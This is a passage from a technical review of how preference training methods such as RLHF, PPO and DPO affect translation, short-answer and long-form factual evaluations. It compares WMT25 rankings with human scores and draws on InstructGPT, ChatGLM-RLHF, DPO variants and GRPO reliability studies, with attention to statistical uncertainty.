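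Three of the automatic ranking's five scores came from the same metric families as the training rewards, although the ranking used a smaller xCOMET and ran GEMBA on other language models. The way Tencent's system produced its final translations is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Many competitors generated several candidates and used a metric to choose among them, either by quality estimation or by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the rest. The organisers' overview lists neither method for Tencent's system.

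Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training signal may explain the gap, and other results from the competition support their caution. For Maasai, the organisers based the automatic ranking on a version of chrF alone, because nobody has shown that learned metrics work for that language. Tencent's system still ranked first on chrF but sixth with human evaluators, and training on xCOMET cannot have inflated its chrF score directly. In Arabic, annotators also gave scores below 4 to a commercial translation service and several other teams' systems, so the problem there was not specific to Tencent's training.

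Systems that are trained on preferences and choose outputs by metric can also do well with human evaluators. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Algharb, an Alibaba system that combines supervised training, two steps of reinforcement learning from preferences, and a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. Annotators ranked it first for English to Chinese, ahead of Tencent's system, although Algharb's automatic score was clearly worse.

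### One model with and without preference training

Comparing different companies' systems cannot isolate the effect of training, because the systems differ in almost everything. WMT25 includes a closer comparison. Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version of its Command A model with preference tuning, minimum Bayes risk decoding and reasoning, and the organisers separately tested the ordinary Command A. Human evaluators assessed both in eight language pairs. A lower automatic rank is better. The Korean scores are MQM penalties, so closer to zero is better.

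| Language pair | Automatic rank, ordinary and WMT version | Human score, ordinary and WMT version |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8, 3.6 | 76.4, 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4, 3.9 | 84.0, 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6, 1.3 | 86.4, 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4, 2.6 | 73.2, 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0, 2.9 | −4.7, −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9, 6.4 | 1.3, 1.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8, 2.1 | 86.8, 85.6 |
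| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6, 4.1 | 74.0, 34.6 |

The automatic rank improved in all eight pairs. The human ranks clearly improved in the first three and clearly worsened in the last two, while the ranges for Italian, Korean and Maasai overlap. These differences may come partly from the changes in decoding and prompting, not only from preference training. The size of the automatic gain was also a poor predictor of the change in human score. The automatic gain was about five places for Czech, where the human score rose by 6 points, and almost as large for Egyptian Arabic, where the human score fell by 39.

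## What the same training does to short answers and to long outputs

Preference training can make people like a model's long answers more while weakening skills that short-answer tests measure. To detect this, researchers have to test the same models on both long and short answers. Early studies used translation, scored with BLEU, as one of the tests for lost skills.

### Translation as a check for lost skills

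The OpenAI team that set out the standard RLHF recipe in 2022 called its models InstructGPT and tested them on 1,500 French sentences from a 2015 WMT set, and on DROP and SQuAD. In DROP and SQuAD, a model reads a passage and gives a short answer. The table shows BLEU for translation into English and F1, the overlap with the answer key, for the reading tests. All four models have 175 billion parameters.

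| Model | BLEU | DROP | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 38.9 | 27.5 | 64.3 |
| Supervised | 36.9 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| PPO | 24.2 | 13.1 | 43.7 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 34.3 | 15.2 | 59.9 |

PPO lowered BLEU to almost 13 points below the supervised model's score. For the version in the last row, the team also trained the model to predict ordinary text during PPO by adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$ to the objective, where $\gamma$ sets the weight. This recovered 10 of the lost points but hardly changed how often the contractors preferred the model's outputs, so a preference test alone would not have revealed the difference in BLEU.

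A drop in BLEU can also mean that only the style has changed. Suppose the reference is "The committee did not approve the budget" and a model writes "Here is my translation: The committee did not approve the budget". Ignoring punctuation, 7 of its 11 words, 6 of 10 word pairs, 5 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 runs of four match the reference, so its BLEU is

$$100 \times \Big(\tfrac{7}{11}\cdot\tfrac{6}{10}\cdot\tfrac{5}{9}\cdot\tfrac{4}{8}\Big)^{1/4} \approx 57$$

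The translation is perfect, but four polite words lower its score by 43 points. Reading tests have the same weakness. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the answer key is "25 to 44". The answer "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" scores only 40% on plain word overlap, because 9 of its 12 words are not in the key.

The InstructGPT results partly test this explanation. When the prompt included example translations, which show the expected format, the PPO model's BLEU rose only from 24.2 to 26.6. The version trained with pretraining text scored 36.8 with the same kind of prompt. Extra words around the translation are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the PPO model may still have chosen freer wording. Bilingual readers or a learned metric could have distinguished freer wording from worse translation.

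In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss of ability during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts, then repeatedly generated several responses to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, French-to-English BLEU and the reading scores kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later, so the apparent loss of ability depended on both the test and when the researchers measured it.

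Most of the remedies they tried, such as stopping early or penalising changes to the model's weights, protected skills at the expense of reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the models before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before preference training, $\theta$ is the model after it, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A refined version uses different values of $\alpha$ for different layers. Lin and colleagues applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. BLEU rose from 36.55 to 37.23, the average reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, from 8.1% to 9.3%. With 805 instructions, the gain in win rate could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the loss that a strict trade-off would predict.

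### Gains by category in ChatGLM

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe the preference training of a Chinese chat service. They collected about 222,000 human comparisons for a reward model, then trained models of 6 and 32 billion parameters with PPO and with DPO. GPT-4 rated the answers to 683 AlignBench questions from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for each. The table shows how much each average rating changed from the supervised model's.

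| Category | 6B, DPO | 6B, PPO | 32B, DPO | 32B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | +0.74 | +0.29 | +1.21 | +1.05 |
| Role-play | +0.32 | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.58 |
| Writing | +0.13 | +0.41 | +0.52 | +0.47 |
| Basic language tasks | −0.27 | +0.07 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Advanced Chinese | −0.57 | −0.09 | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Professional knowledge | +0.84 | +1.13 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Mathematics | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.25 | −0.02 |
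| Logic | −0.21 | −0.12 | +0.18 | +0.60 |
| Overall | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.38 |

The 32B model improved most on open questions and little or not at all in mathematics. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences reflect style and format more than careful reasoning. The table only partly supports this, because with PPO the 32B model gained more in logic than in writing, and the 6B model gained most in professional knowledge and mathematics. The 6B model's mathematics rating started at only 2.71, so it had more room to improve.

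The human evaluation fits their explanation better. It compared the 32B PPO model with the supervised model on 400 instructions, 50 in each of eight categories. The published percentages correspond to 20 wins, 26 ties and 4 losses for the PPO model in creative writing, and 8 wins, 35 ties and 7 losses in mathematics. Its net lead was 32 percentage points in creative writing and 2 in mathematics. The 30-point difference has a standard error of about 12, so it is probably real, though it compares the largest and smallest of the eight leads. People gave the PPO model 10 wins and 8 losses in logic, which is much weaker support than GPT-4's higher ratings on AlignBench.

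Mathematics also leaves less room for preferences. Two answers that reach the same number will often tie, so a model can win clearly only by solving a problem the other gets wrong. One model or the other still won on 15 of the 50 problems, so the small net lead means that PPO's gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Longer answers may explain some of the 32B model's gains, since its average answer grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. They can't explain the 6B PPO model's overall gain, because its average answer shrank from 255 tokens to 237. The 6B DPO model's answers averaged 428 tokens, but its overall rating was still lower than the PPO model's.

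### Whether one method stays ahead

DPO did better than PPO on open questions and role-play at both sizes, while PPO did better on logic and both language categories. On mathematics and writing, PPO did better at 6B and DPO did better at 32B. Based on these results, developers of a role-playing chatbot and of a tutoring system could choose different methods.

Many of these leads are small. If the difference between two models' ratings on a single question has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.08 over all 683 questions and 0.22 over a typical category. In that case, PPO's overall lead of 0.07 at 32B could easily be chance. Several categories favoured the same method at both sizes, which is better evidence than any one gap.

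In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with three variants. Two of them, KTO and CPO, appeared earlier in work on factual accuracy and translation. The third, IPO, trains the model towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected outputs instead of an ever larger one. They trained Mistral-Instruct-7B on UltraFeedback with each method and compared the results with those of supervised training on another set of chats. MT-Bench is a chat test that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The other columns give percentages on short-answer tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

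| Training | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.47 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 49.5 |
| DPO | 7.51 | 33.6 | 61.6 | 68.2 |
| IPO | 7.60 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 67.0 |
| KTO | 7.51 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
| CPO | 7.08 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 63.9 |

CPO came last on MT-Bench, which tests chat, and first on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. Its lead over KTO, IPO and supervised training on GSM8K is less than one point, which chance could easily explain with 1,319 problems. DPO's 5-point deficit on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as chance. Since DPO beat CPO on MT-Bench, the clearest reversal is between these two methods. CPO had also beaten DPO in translation.

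The order on MT-Bench depended on the starting model as well:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pretrained only | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| Mistral after supervised training | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

IPO ranks last in two rows and first in the third. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods, but on MT-Bench it leads only when training starts from the pretrained model. MT-Bench has 160 questions, so gaps of about 0.1 mean little. The training settings may also matter, since Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO needs a much higher learning rate for fixed tests than for chat. Saeidi and colleagues did not test PPO or any other RLHF baseline, so their rankings don't show how these methods compare with reinforcement learning.

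### Rankings across five multilingual tasks

Translation is one of five tasks in a wider competition that Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*. It uses the WMT25 translation texts and adds:

- 90 puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, in each of 15 languages, with a short final answer in square brackets;
- 100 open-ended writing prompts, adapted to 20 combinations of language, country and script;
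- 350 sets of product or restaurant reviews to summarize in each of 14 languages, most of them written in other languages;
- outputs from the translation, writing and summarization tasks, which a model has to judge, with its scores then compared with people's.

No team submitted a valid system, so the organisers tested 20 existing models, from Mistral 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that scores varied substantially across tasks and languages, which is a reason not to treat one task as a substitute for the rest. But scores can vary because one task is harder for every model, so this variation does not by itself mean that the models' ranking changed. With 90 puzzles in a language, a model's score also has a standard error of up to 5 points, so two models of similar ability could easily swap ranks by chance.

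Even a large change of rank would be weak evidence about preference training, because the models differ in size, training data and purpose. For example, Kocmi and colleagues included Tower+, from a family of translation models, alongside general chat models. An informative experiment would test one starting model on all five tasks before and after each kind of preference training. WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) comes closer to this, since its stated aim is to analyse methods for producing small multilingual models. WMT26 takes place on 28 and 29 October 2026.

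### The same fact in a short answer and a long one

Short and long tests of the same facts can give different results. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) measured how often this happens using 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. For each article, they had a language model write five factual questions and one longer query asking for all five facts, then checked the questions by hand. They gave both versions to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each fact as right or wrong.

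Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered each question separately. The short and long answers agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, for 73% to 78% of facts. For most models, more than half of this agreement came from facts they got wrong in both formats. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ, as with "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" for a war that lasted from 264 to 241 BCE.

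Some of the measured disagreement comes from errors by the judge, Gemini. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If the annotator was always right and Gemini's errors were independent, a disagreement would be measured on about 12% of facts even for a perfectly consistent model. Correcting for this reduces the range to roughly 13% to 19%, which is still enough for two training methods to look equal on short questions and differ on long answers.

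Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The team suggests that each additional request makes recall harder. Easier facts may also have come first more often. Asking for the same facts separately and comparing the accuracy would show how much of the decline comes from this ordering.

ul Islam and colleagues also report momentum. A model was right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row and 24% of the time after three errors in a row. They interpret this as success and failure reinforcing themselves within an answer, but the mixture of famous and obscure topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts about famous topics and 20% of those about obscure ones, and each fact is independent of the last. Four correct facts then make it very likely that the topic is famous, so the chance of another correct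 fact is about 60%. After three errors the chance is about 24%. These are almost the published figures, without any momentum.

The study covers existing models and does not compare them before and after preference training. Its results are a reason to test long answers directly, but they do not show whether preference training widens or narrows the gap.

### Training on short and long questions together

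In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on both short-form and long-form questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The short-form questions were trivia questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. Some long-form questions came with a source document. The team made others by turning trivia questions into open-ended ones, and showed the source documents for these only to the model that checked the answers.

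A short answer earned 1 if it matched the key, 0.1 if the model declined to answer, 0 if it was wrong and −0.2 if it was in the wrong format. Guessing therefore pays whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. For a long answer, the reward was

$$f(y) = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

Here $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if the sources support every claim and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for one that gives only what the question requires.

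The density penalty is too small to make long answers score higher than short ones when a model makes occasional mistakes. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, as in the binary RAR example, a bare answer with five claims scores 0.57 on average after the penalty, and a rich one with 20 claims scores 0.36.

The table compares the models before and after the version of training in which the checker also read a summary of the model's reasoning. The FActScore (biography) and LongFact tests had 100 prompts each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims using web search.

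| Measure | Qwen3-4B, before and after | MiMo-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct | 33.7%, 45.4% | 36.5%, 45.9% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 65.9%, 28.9% | 61.5%, 27.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 2.7%, 1.8% | 1.9%, 2.2% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 70.6%, 13.0% | 51.1%, 14.2% |
| FActScore, claims supported | 28.7% of 16.6, 75.7% of 8.0 | 19.1% of 19.7, 27.2% of 11.3 |
| LongFact, claims supported | 89.9% of 22.6, 97.3% of 14.7 | 84.7% of 23.3, 91.2% of 15.9 |

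Errors fell sharply in both formats, but the models also made fewer claims. Qwen3-4B's supported claims fell from about 20 to 14 per LongFact answer and rose from about five to six per biography. The share of biographies without any error rose from 5% to 44%, but that figure is misleading because an answer with no claims counts as free of errors, and the trained Qwen3 models declined about 30% of the biography prompts.

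On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the share of correct answers stayed at about 2% while wrong answers became much rarer, so the models had learned when to decline without learning more facts. TriviaQA scores did rise, but training used TriviaQA questions and an exact-match reward, which could have taught the models the expected form of answer. The tendency to decline was also easily lost. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the team removed that instruction from every test prompt, the model did not decline any of the unanswerable questions.

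Wang and colleagues compared each trained model only with its starting point. They ran no RLHF baseline and did not train models on only short or only long questions. Performance on both formats improved under joint training, but these results don't show whether training on one helped the other.

### The case for short-answer tests

Short-answer tests are much cheaper to run than tests of long outputs. Saeidi and colleagues list the cost of GPT-4 as a limit on research that uses MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, and Hou and colleagues had two people assess each of their 400 instructions. A program can mark all of GSM8K at almost no cost. GSM8K scores are also fairly precise, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that solves 38% of the problems. The PPO model's net lead in each of ChatGLM's human-evaluated categories has a standard error of roughly 7 to 10 points.

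Style also affects correctness scores less than preference judgments, because confident prose and extra detail do not make a wrong number right. On long answers, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward for length alone was enough to beat the supervised model. Human approval can rise without correctness, so a researcher who relies only on preferences cannot tell whether a model has become more accurate or merely more persuasive.

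These advantages are greatest when a test marks correct, wrong and declined answers separately, as SimpleQA does. Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 model looked much more accurate on LongFact after training, and readers could easily have attributed this to better knowledge. Testing on SimpleQA ruled out that explanation with little effort. But because SimpleQA answers are one line long and have no detail to lose, the test could not have shown that the LongFact answers had lost almost a third of their supported claims.
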